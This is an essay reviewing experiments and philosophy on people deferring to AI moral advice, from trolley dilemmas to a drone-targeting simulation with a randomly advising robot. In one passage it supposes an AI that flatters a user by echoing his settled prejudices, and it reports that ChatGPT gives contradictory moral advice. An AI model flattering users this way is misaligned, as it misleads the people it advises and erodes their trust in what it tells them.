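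People say they are reluctant to ask an AI for moral advice, even though advice, unlike a decision made by a machine, leaves them the final say. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 US adults how willing they would be to consider asking an AI for moral advice. The average answer was 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

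### Contradictory advice that still changed answers

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether ChatGPT's advice affects people's moral judgments. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person. Participants read an argument by ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor, and then gave their own judgment. Most participants approved of the sacrifice after reading that it was right, but only a minority did after reading that it was wrong. The advice influenced participants whichever source it was attributed to, and they underestimated its effect on them.

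Everyone in that experiment received advice, so it couldn't show whether both arguments or only one had influenced people. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a comparison group. The first study asked 111 Japanese adults four questions without advice. In the second, 1,814 others each answered one of those questions after reading a short argument that GPT-4 had written for one of the two options. Half read that the argument came from ChatGPT, and half read that it came from an expert.

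| Option | Chose it without advice | Effect of ChatGPT's advice in favour | Effect of ChatGPT's advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever so that a train kills one worker instead of five | 50.5% | More chose it | Fewer chose it |
| Push a person off a bridge to stop the train | 22.5% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Take 90,000 yen now instead of 100,000 yen in a year | 50.5% | No clear effect | Fewer chose it |
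| Have surgery from a man with 20 years' experience instead of a woman with 30 | 21.6% | More chose it | Little effect |

The expert label produced the same pattern, except that the expert's advice to take the smaller sum immediately did persuade people.

Ikeda suggests that logical arguments can't overcome people's strong negative feelings about pushing someone to their death. Another possible explanation is that most people had already made up their minds about the bridge. The surgeon question makes this less likely, because about as few people chose the male surgeon without advice, and an argument in his favour still persuaded some.

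The group without advice answered three weeks earlier and as part of a longer questionnaire, which makes comparisons with that group less certain. It can't explain why opposite arguments about the lever led to different answers, because Ikeda assigned the arguments at random.

Ikeda also found that people who said they had difficulty making decisions and often reconsidered them were more likely to report that the advice had changed their answer, whether it came from ChatGPT or the expert. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. However, these self-reports are accurate only if people know what they would have answered without the advice, and Krügel's participants were bad at judging that.

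Approving of pulling a lever in a hypothetical dilemma has no real consequences. But Leib and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, published in 2024, in which people could earn more by lying. They lied more after reading advice that encouraged dishonesty, and they followed AI and human advice to a similar extent.

### Seeing the advice and knowing who wrote it

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used moral problems more ordinary than the trolley problem. They came from twenty letters to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, on topics such as infidelity and whether it is acceptable to move someone's unattended beach gear. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered each letter in the column, and GPT-4 wrote its own answer to each after seeing one of his replies as an example of style.

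In a pilot study with 187 people, participants who didn't know the sources rated the two kinds of answer about equally useful. When they had to pick one, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. Eleven of the academics and clergy with expertise in ethics in the pilot took part in this comparison. They picked GPT-4's answer 55.5% of the time, but with so few people, this slight preference could be due to chance.

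The main experiment randomly divided 642 people into three groups. Each person considered five of the letters.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|
| Only the letter | Receiving advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with sources named | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 53.2% |
| Both answers, with sources hidden | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 46.3% |

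The second and third groups differed only in whether they knew the sources, so the label effect is 6.9 percentage points. The gap between the first two groups is 19.4 points, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from reading the advice because, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, the question changed too. Someone can find an AI's answer more useful and still prefer to consult a person, as Merkle's investors did when most of them chose a human professional despite following ChatGPT more often.

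The 6.9 points may reflect extra credit for Appiah, a distinguished columnist, more than a penalty for AI. Participants also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that naming the sources raised the average rating of Appiah's answers from about 4.9 to 5.2 and lowered GPT-4's from about 5.0 to 4.9. The drop for GPT-4 was small enough to be due to chance. The label effect might therefore be smaller if the human were a stranger.

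For four of the twenty letters, however, people favoured the AI less after reading both answers than the first group did before reading any. These letters were less emotional than the others, and Appiah told the writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answers were abstract.

None of these figures measures deference directly, because participants imagined being the letter's writer but had no answer of their own to revise and no decision to make.

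Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people read the arguments in AI advice before telling them where it came from, though they recognise the risk of manipulation. This seems defensible if people learn the source before they decide. Never telling them would be harder to justify, because it withholds something that many people care about. It would also achieve little, since hiding the sources changed about 7 choices in 100 in this experiment.

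### Moral Turing tests

Other researchers have compared moral judgments by AI and humans in "moral Turing tests", named after Alan Turing's proposed test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. Aharoni and colleagues gave participants ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. The actions included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the answer the researchers judged best among those from 68 philosophy students.

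Participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it when asked who wrote them. On average, they agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student, and they found GPT-4 more intelligent in about three more. They saw no difference in compassion. After the researchers told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified that passage more than half the time.

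It is easier to outperform introductory philosophy students than to match a professional ethicist. Most people also know without advice that armed robbery is wrong, so the ratings mainly reflect how well each passage explained its verdict.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used harder cases, but older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants read answers to everyday questions and moral dilemmas, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for a newer one. They agreed more with the human answers on everyday questions. On dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as the footbridge dilemma, they agreed more with the AI answers, although this was clear only for the newer model.

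At the same time, people agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But the disagreement may have caused the belief, since a reader who finds an answer cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it. The researchers didn't control what participants believed, so the study can't separate these explanations. Meincke's experiment did control this, by naming the sources for one group and hiding them from another, and found only a modest difference between the groups.

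### Advice from a teammate

In most of these studies, people first met the advisor during the experiment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Both gave the same kinds of help, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

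The cadets then had to choose who would die in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which meant about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, which meant about 4 million. They first answered alone. Their assistant then advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they answered again. Finally, the assistant advised them to minimise civilian deaths, and they answered a third time.

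After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers (49%), as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%). Tossell and colleagues conclude that the robot was as influential as the person, but the groups are so small that a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 25 percentage points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's.

Of the 30 cadets who changed their answers after the first piece of advice, 28 (93%) changed them again after the opposite advice. That rate describes only cadets who had already changed their answers once, not the whole group. The study's totals imply that only about six of the 32 who had kept their first answer changed it after the second piece of advice.

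The second piece of advice also pointed most cadets back to their first answers, which leaned toward protecting civilians. A cadet who regretted changing her answer could return to her original view and appear to be following the new advice. Sixteen of the 30 ended with exactly the answer they had started with. Because every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, the study can't show whether advice to sacrifice civilians would have been as effective if it had come second.

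About a third of all 62 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one finished less so. The advice may have had a lasting effect, but the shift could also come from thinking about the problem for longer, since no group answered three times without advice. No group received the same advice from a stranger either, so we can't tell whether the three months made a difference. One cadet with a human assistant wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the project's name for the assistant.

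The cadets' explanations suggest that many of them didn't simply obey. Cadets gave a reason like "just following orders" in fewer than 8% of the explanations at either stage. A common reason for changing was that the new option had the fewest deaths, and a cadet convinced by that was responding to a reason more than deferring. Several cadets who worked with the robot doubted that a computer could understand morality, while no one raised this doubt about the human.

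### Do reasons make the difference?

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether an AI has more influence when it gives reasons. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people hear a group give an answer that seems wrong before giving their own. The study involved 165 people in Russia and used moral dilemmas similar to the trolley problem.

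One group of participants heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI's, that gave only a verdict. Another heard the same voice also give a reason in a sentence or two, such as that the choice would save more lives. A third joined a video call with six actors posing as participants, who all gave the same answer. A control group heard no one else's answers. On most of the dilemmas, the AI or the actors chose options that went against common moral views.

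People conformed significantly more to the AI when it gave reasons than when it gave only verdicts, a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. When the AI gave reasons, conformity to it wasn't measurably different from conformity to the six actors.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 3% when the AI gave reasons and 1% when it gave only verdicts. The actors seem to have changed what people were willing to say in front of others, while the AI's reasons changed some people's actual judgments. In interviews afterwards, people who had heard only the AI's verdicts often dismissed it as badly trained. Those who had heard reasons were more likely to describe it as knowledgeable about ethics.

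The actors gave no reasons, so the study can't show whether an AI's reasons are more persuasive than a person's. It is also hard to tell how far people's answers shifted. Venerina and colleagues calculated conformity as the distance from "predicted" answers based on the control group, and counted a smaller distance as more conformity, even though the advice usually opposed the control group's answers. They don't explain this clearly or report testing whether verdicts without reasons had any effect compared with no advice.

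Still, the result agrees with Jones's finding that arguments made a chatbot more persuasive on factual questions. Reasons may matter even more on moral questions, because people have little basis for judging a verdict given without them. Someone who doubts an AI's answer about physics can check its track record, but it is much less clear what would count as a track record in ethics.

The experiment also can't show how much of the AI's influence was deference. One of the AI's justifications used the principle of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause harm that you foresee but don't intend. Some participants may have understood the principle and thought it applied, while others may just have been impressed by its name.

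### Advice that fits what people already believe

People's response to an AI's moral verdict also depends on whether it suits their politics. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about an AI that had found a suspicious pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, which would worry liberals more, a loan manager had rejected an unusual number of same-sex couples. In another, which would worry conservatives more, a judge had ruled against companies unusually often in pollution cases.

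Participants were more willing to investigate a person when the AI's finding fitted their own political views. In the first experiment, participants who were one standard deviation more conservative were 0.16 standard deviations less willing to act on findings that fitted liberal views and 0.15 more willing to act on findings that fitted conservative views. Liu and Moore had expected the effect to be stronger among conservatives, but it was stronger among liberals. However, the samples leaned left and included relatively few conservatives.

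In the third experiment, people with a more positive view of AI in general trusted its verdict more and thought it fairer, but they weren't clearly more willing to act on it.

Treating the two findings differently isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who believes that banks often discriminate against same-sex couples has a reason to find that accusation more plausible. She may also want an investigation because she thinks the possible harm is worse, even if both accusations are equally likely to be true. No one in these experiments read about a human who had found the same pattern, so people might treat human accusations the same way. The participants were also judging someone else's conduct, which is different from accepting advice about their own.

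People may also distrust an AI's moral advice partly because of what they expect it to say. Myers and Everett (2025) state their main findings in their title, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. A utilitarian advisor recommends whatever has the best overall result, even if it harms someone. Tossell and colleagues describe the same work as showing that people doubt that AI shares human values and prefer advisors who avoid such harm.

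That expectation can be wrong. The two models in Garcia's study were no more likely than humans to endorse sacrificing one person for several, and the newer one was less likely to do so when the harm was direct and personal. Participants tended to disagree with answers that contained words such as "save", "lives" and "deaths", and to agree with those that contained "murder". But this may be due more to the dilemmas than to AI, because words like "save" are common in cases where most people reject the sacrifice anyway.

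People sometimes follow AI advice even when they distrust it. About half of Tossell's cadets moved toward the utilitarian option, the one with the fewest total deaths. Liu and Moore describe an experiment by Aydin and Malle (2024) in which AI and human legal advisors were equally persuasive, although people approved of and trusted the humans more.

### Does following an AI bring more blame?

People may avoid AI advice on moral questions for fear of blame, as they may when the stakes are high. Leib and colleagues used real money to test whether following an AI brings harsher judgment. First, 60 people chose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while £1.60 went to a carbon offset scheme. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either a person or GPT-4.

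Another 633 people then evaluated these choices. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money to punish each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The table shows the average number of points they spent when the decision-maker had kept all the money.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Written by a human | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

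Evaluators gave selfish people who had received no advice an average of 5.41 points. They judged selfish people less harshly for following selfish advice and more harshly for ignoring generous advice. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference. With 633 evaluators, this is fairly strong evidence, as the confidence interval for selfish advice rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point between human and AI advice.

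Evaluators considered selfish people more responsible for their choice when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but didn't punish them more. This counts against the idea that people who follow AI advice face harsher penalties, at least when the stakes are a few pounds. But people may avoid AI advice if they wrongly expect to be blamed for taking it. The evaluators knew only what the advice recommended and never read it, so a persuasive argument from either source might have been a better excuse.

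### The relative importance of the source

Experiments that varied more than one of these influences allow the fairest comparison. In Leib's experiment, changing the advice from selfish to generous raised the punishment for selfishness by about 1.8 points, while changing its source made a difference of at most 0.2 points. Krügel, Ikeda and Tossell also found that the recommendation mattered more than its apparent source, although Tossell's groups were too small to rule out a sizeable effect of the source. Meincke found a clear but modest label effect.

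The evidence on the other influences is less direct. Only Venerina's experiment varied whether the AI gave reasons, and its measure is hard to interpret. Prior beliefs clearly limit what advice can do, since an argument that changed people's minds about the lever dilemma didn't do so for the bridge dilemma. But none of these experiments compares a strong argument against someone's beliefs with a weak argument that supports them, so we don't know which would influence people more.

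As with financial advice, the source may matter most when people are deciding whether to ask an AI at all. Someone who would never ask a chatbot whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair is safe from its bad advice and misses its good advice. But that reluctance may offer little protection if the answer appears unrequested, for instance at the top of a page of search results. Once she has read a plausible argument, knowing that an AI wrote it will probably do little to reduce its influence. (Whether that influence is excessive is a harder question, because moral problems rarely come with an answer key.)

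## Can moral deference be too high or too low when there is no answer key?

People disagree about the right answers to many moral questions, so researchers can't compare how much people defer to AI with how accurate its advice is. If a woman follows a chatbot's advice on whether to move her father into a care home, researchers have no agreed record of the chatbot's accuracy to help them judge whether she should have trusted it.

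Even without an answer key, a person's deference to moral advice can be mistaken in ways that others can detect. Many moral decisions depend partly on facts, and on those she can match her trust to the adviser's accuracy, as with any factual advice. Where decisions depend on values, some tests can reveal bad advice or careless deference, though passing them doesn't prove that the advice was good.

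Researchers who test the moral judgment of AI systems face the same difficulty. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that do this and found that 52 compared the AI's verdicts with a reference answer, which might come from crowd-workers or experts. They object that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with. Only ten papers checked whether a reasonable person could accept the verdict.

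### Facts and values in the same decision

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. An AI makes these estimates:

| | Chance of survival with the bed | Chance of survival without it | Years of life left after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, 75 | 80% | 20% | 10 |
| Omar, 30 | 50% | 10% | 50 |

The bed would raise Vera's chance of survival by 60 percentage points and Omar's by 40, so a doctor who wants to save the most lives should choose Vera. But it would add an average of 6 years to Vera's life and 20 to Omar's, so a doctor who wants to save the most years of life should choose Omar.

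The survival estimates are forecasts, so the hospital can check how accurate such forecasts were for earlier patients, and the doctor should rely on them accordingly. Errors in them can also change who should get the bed. If the bed would raise Vera's chance by only 30 points, Omar would be the better choice on either view. But records of earlier patients cannot show whether saving more lives matters more than saving more years of life.

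An AI that simply recommends Vera combines a forecast with a value judgment. A doctor who cares more about years of life might reject the recommendation while fully trusting the forecast. Another doctor might accept it without noticing that the AI had settled an ethical question for her. If the AI gave its estimates separately, both doctors could defer to it on survival and decide for themselves what to do.

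Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, distinguishes three kinds of moral deference, starting with the least troubling:

- Empirical: relying on someone's knowledge of the facts behind a moral question, such as whether certain animals can suffer.
- Derivative: relying on someone to work out what your own values imply. Howell's example is a person who believes in both honesty and honouring his parents, and asks a priest whether to tell them that they were bad parents.
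- Foundational: adopting a value you didn't have before because someone else holds it.

Deference on factual questions rarely bothers anyone. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of John, who wants to donate to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar and asks a friend in the non-profit sector which one that is.

The line between facts and values can be hard to draw, however. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) describes Susan, whose friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class. Susan may know exactly how the pranks affect the girl and still be unsure whether they amount to bullying.

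### What does a person lose by deferring?

Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. Many people who happily follow directions from a map app feel that something would be wrong with following this one, even if they knew it was reliable. Their objection can't be that the app makes mistakes, so an answer key wouldn't remove it.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, sets out a well-known explanation, which Hills first developed in 2009. It concerns bare verdicts, such as "eating meat is wrong", that come without reasons:

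1. An action has moral worth only if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, she must understand why the action is right.
3. Someone else's verdict can give her the knowledge that it is right, but not this understanding.
4. So if she acts only on the verdict, she may do the right thing, but her action has no moral worth.

Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, put it in her own words and apply the same reasoning to similar cases. These abilities take practice. Howell gives the example of someone who learns from the app that it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason. That person may have no idea whether it is also wrong to hurt animals that have no concept of themselves.

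People may be able to act for the right reasons without moral understanding. Howell describes two people who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally tells it because lying is wrong. Sally seems to be acting for the right reason, although she learned it from someone else. A defender of Hills can reply that the fact that lying is wrong doesn't explain why it is wrong. The explanation might be that lies manipulate people, and Sally may not have grasped that.

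The third premise is also open to dispute when an advisor explains its verdict, as chatbots usually do. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperative testimony can convey moral understanding.

Sliwa objects more generally that people rely on moral testimony all the time and call it advice. An engaged couple, Tom and Sara, wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents to pay more for the wedding. They stand to gain if the answer is yes, so they don't trust their own judgment and ask a friend. Other people seek advice because someone else is better at recognising unfairness or racism, perhaps from experience. A doctor might ask a colleague to look at an X-ray for the same two reasons, bias and lack of practice, and nobody would criticise her for accepting the answer.

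Hills accepts that deferring is sometimes right. A temperate person might have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to copy her. Likewise, a person with poor moral judgment may do better to follow someone else's, even though a fully virtuous person wouldn't need to. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if understanding is better than mere knowledge, people don't gain understanding by ignoring reliable testimony.

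This seems right, so Hills's argument gives people more reason to ask an AI for its reasons than to reject its verdicts. It also identifies a loss that calibration does not measure, since two people could have the same record of following good advice and rejecting bad advice even if only one of them learned to handle the next case alone.

### Can anyone identify a moral expert?

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath asks why moral deference seems odder than other deference. The puzzle is for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks:

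1. If there are such facts, some people should know them better than others do.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should seem no odder than deferring to experts on geography.
3. But it does seem odder.

Together these premises count against realism. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the third with two cases. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, which seems fine. John slaps a colleague at a seminar, and his only defence is that a moral expert told him it was permissible, which does not seem fine.

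Sliwa replies that cases like this seem odd for other reasons. One of her examples is a man who sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save the child. We are disturbed that he needs to ask. In other cases the question is so controversial that a friend's opinion is weak evidence, as it would be on any controversial subject. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead attributes the oddness to people deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are. If that is the explanation, deferring to an AI would stop seeming odd once people had good evidence that it was better placed to judge.

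Evidence that an advisor is reliable on moral questions is hard to get, because checking its record requires knowing the right answers, and a person who knows them doesn't need the advisor. Howell suggests two ways around this. A person could test the advisor on moral questions she is good at and then defer on others, or she could take other people's word for its reliability, as people do with scientists.

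Sound verdicts on clear moral cases and endorsements from other people are both less convincing grounds for trusting an AI advisor than for trusting a human one. A chatbot may condemn theft and cruelty because its training text is full of such verdicts, so these answers are weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual family dispute. The people who vouch for it have to decide what counts as good moral judgment, and Michael Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian might therefore certify an advisor that a follower of Kant would reject.

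### Deferring to avoid wronging others

David Enoch's *Moral Deference* (2014) argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer because, other things being equal, they should minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and following a better judge sometimes lowers that risk. Suppose a manager deciding whether to dismiss an employee has a 30% chance of wronging him if she relies on herself and a 20% chance if she follows an advisor. On Enoch's principle, she should follow the advisor. Her wish to work it out alone seems a poor reason to expose him to the extra risk.

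Enoch still thinks there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and he attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgments. These emotions respond to what makes an action wrong, such as someone's pain, rather than to wrongness in the abstract, so a person who knows only that an action is wrong has nothing specific to feel bad about.

This argument is hard to apply to AI because the manager can't measure the 20% error rate without an answer key. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI errs in 20% of such cases and a 40% chance that it errs in 50% of them, her estimate of its error rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. That is higher than her own 30%, so she should rely on herself. But her 30% is also a guess, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that she should trust her own judgment over the AI's.

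Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, offers a reply that doesn't depend on the numbers. People who refuse to take a moral verdict on trust often do so because they think they should answer the question themselves, not because they think the advisor is unreliable. Hills holds that they should answer it themselves if they can do it properly. Her view is easier to accept when the person deciding will bear the consequences than when the employee will.

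### From human testimony to AI advice

Philosophers have since applied these arguments to actual AI systems. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, consider deference to language models especially inappropriate because the models produce statistically likely text without any concern for truth. They think being persuaded by a model's reasons is fine, because the reader then relies on her own judgment. Their argument against deference seems too strong, since people rightly rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth either. A better reason for caution is that there is no way to check a model's moral accuracy.

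Landes and colleagues also ran three studies of how people actually respond to advice about everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In the first, participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than AI but found advice from both equally persuasive. In the second, participants used a real language model that had earlier given them either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, and the model was equally persuasive in both cases. In the third, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made a recommendation less persuasive.

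A bad record didn't put these people off, so they weren't deferring to a source they had found reliable. They didn't seem to need the AI's reasons either. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice by whether it seems good enough. Alternatively, people may have supplied the reasons themselves. It's easy to think of a reason to pick up litter, so a recommendation without reasons may have been enough to remind them.

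In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue, as a conclusion for designers, that AI advisors improve people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally instead of merely telling them what to do.

### Four substitutes for an answer key

The simplest substitute for an answer key is a test of consistency. An advisor should give the same answer when someone rewords a case without changing anything that matters. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 28 tested the consistency of moral judgments. Inconsistency also limits accuracy. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions in two wordings each, and changes its answer on 30 of them. If every question has a right answer, one of the two answers to each of those 30 must be wrong, so at most 170 of the 200 answers (85%) can be right. ChatGPT fails this test on the trolley problem, where it has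 given contradictory advice.

But the AI could also be wrong both times on the other 70 questions, which would make it right only 15% of the time. An advisor that sided with the employer in every workplace dispute would be perfectly consistent. Howell describes a human equivalent called Alastair, a trained ethicist who can defend all his verdicts and make his opponents look silly, but who made a subtle mistake somewhere in his reasoning.

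Researchers can also test whether a person's judgment stays the same under opposite advice. If she approves of a sacrifice after reading one argument but would have rejected it after reading another, at least one of those answers is wrong. The cadets who changed their answers after one piece of advice and again after the opposite advice may have been deferring too much.

However, a dogmatist passes this test by never changing his mind, while a thoughtful person can fail it by responding sensibly to new information. For example, an accountant might plan to report a colleague for padding his expenses. She changes her mind when an AI points out that he could lose his visa, then changes it back when the AI points out that a junior employee is getting the blame.

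A third standard is the person's own considered judgment, meaning what she would think if she knew the facts, were calm and had taken her time. It works well when she has a temporary bias. For example, a lecturer who is angry with a disruptive student might reject an AI's suggestion to raise the mark on his essay, then reread the essay a week later and agree with the AI, in which case she deferred too little by her own standards.

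By the same standard, an AI that flattered a user by repeating his settled prejudices would seem perfectly reliable because it agreed with his considered judgment, while one that challenged them would seem unreliable. The advice may also have shaped the later judgment, so the lecturer may agree with the AI only because it persuaded her. Researchers could avoid this influence by comparing the advice with the considered judgments of similar people who never saw it.

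An expert panel can catch mistakes that the user would miss. For example, medical ethicists might notice that an AI ignored a patient's right to confidentiality when it gave advice about telling his family the diagnosis. But an average rating can hide a dispute. If half the panel rates a piece of advice 5 out of 5 and the other half rates it 1, it gets the same average as advice that everyone rates 3. Whoever picks the panel also has to decide who counts as an expert, which brings back Cholbi's problem.

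Using ordinary people as raters doesn't solve the problem of having no answer key. Landes and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which people rated an AI's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Scientific American quotes a critic who calls it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd-workers' casual judgments are more reliable than those of Appiah, the ethics columnist. Ratings may also reflect an AI's manner. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 758 people in which those who considered language models more likeable and intelligent also saw them as more capable of moral judgment. The survey asked people to imagine seeking advice, and it can't show that likeability caused the higher opinion.

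Combining the four standards would catch more errors, but all four can miss the same error. In 1850, an advisor that defended slavery could have been consistent, agreed with a slave-owner's considered and stable opinion, and been approved by a panel of his peers.

### Choosing an advisor without a score

When people can't check a moral advisor's accuracy, they have to judge it some other way. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, psychologist Jim Everett says trust in AI depends partly on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people look for an advisor that shares their conclusions, their values or both.

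The experiment's 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The researchers used the questionnaire to infer which option each person's values favoured. Three AI advisors then gave different replies. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would have seen these:

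| Advisor | Reply | How often participants chose this type of advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision, same values | Go to the party, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Same decision, different values | Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Different decision, same values | Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

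Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own. The researchers suggest that people may want an alternative view that starts from their own values. If so, that is encouraging, because an advisor offering such a view could correct someone's conclusions without asking her to adopt new values.

Participants may have ignored the reasons and picked an advisor that agreed with their own decision, a simpler explanation that fits the numbers just as well. The researchers never asked participants what they would do, and a values questionnaire is only a rough guide to that. If the questionnaire predicted the wrong option 40% of the time, people choosing by agreement would pick the only advisor recommending the option it did not predict 40% of the time and split their remaining choices between the other two, at about 30% each. Asking people for their own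 decision first would show which explanation is right. Adding a fourth advisor, with a different decision and different values, would also help.

Participants next considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They didn't see what the advisors would say, and they could decline to use any of them. The preference for the dissenting advisor disappeared, as one would expect if people had been reacting to particular recommendations.

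Participants were also less willing to use any advisor the more control it had. They chose no advisor in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. An advisor that shared a participant's values and inferred decisions had no clear advantage when it would act for them.

Participants with the clearest priorities among their values were the most reluctant to accept help with drafting. The one-third whose competing values differed most in strength turned it down 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the one-third whose values were most evenly matched. Participants with clearer priorities may have felt less need for advice, but the experiment can't show whether their moral judgment was any better.

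## What happens when lives depend on AI advice?

In simulated life-or-death decisions, people often abandon a correct judgment because an AI's advice contradicts it. Doctors, including radiologists, also follow wrong AI advice, and experience only partly protects them. Yet clinicians sometimes hardly improve when they use an AI that is more accurate than they are, so too little deference can also lead to deaths.

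### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 people through a simulation of drone warfare. They reminded participants that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children. Each of the 12 rounds had five steps:

1. Eight grey images of possible targets flashed up for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians.
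2. One of the images reappeared without its symbol. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and how confident she was.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with her.
4. She answered again and rated her confidence again.
5. She decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot introduced itself as a partner that could process images but might make mistakes, and told participants that the decisions were theirs. In fact it disagreed in half of the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right. A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 people.

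| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold back when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answers. Its appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized physical robot had no more influence than one projected on a screen. In the second, people changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

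Random advice deserves no weight, because it is as likely to contradict a right answer as a wrong one. A participant whose first answer is right 72% of the time will still be right in 72% of the rounds where a robot giving random advice disagrees with her. In those rounds, she scores 72% if she always keeps her answer and 28% if she always gives in. If she gives in 58% of the time, with no sense of when she is wrong, she scores about 46%.

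People in the first experiment did better than that, at 54%, so they had some idea of when they had made a mistake. They had also been less confident in the answers they changed (49 out of 100) than in those they kept (66). The second experiment is harder to interpret. In the researchers' statistical model, people again changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but their final accuracy was 41%, lower than the 45% expected if they had changed answers blindly.

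Participants could not know that the advice was random, because nobody told them which answers were right. Their only clue was how often the robot agreed with them, which is weak evidence over twelve rounds. That clue is nearly useless to someone who underrates her own accuracy. If she thinks she is right only 55% of the time, she will expect a robot that is right 90% of the time to agree with her in 54% of rounds, compared with 50% for a random one.

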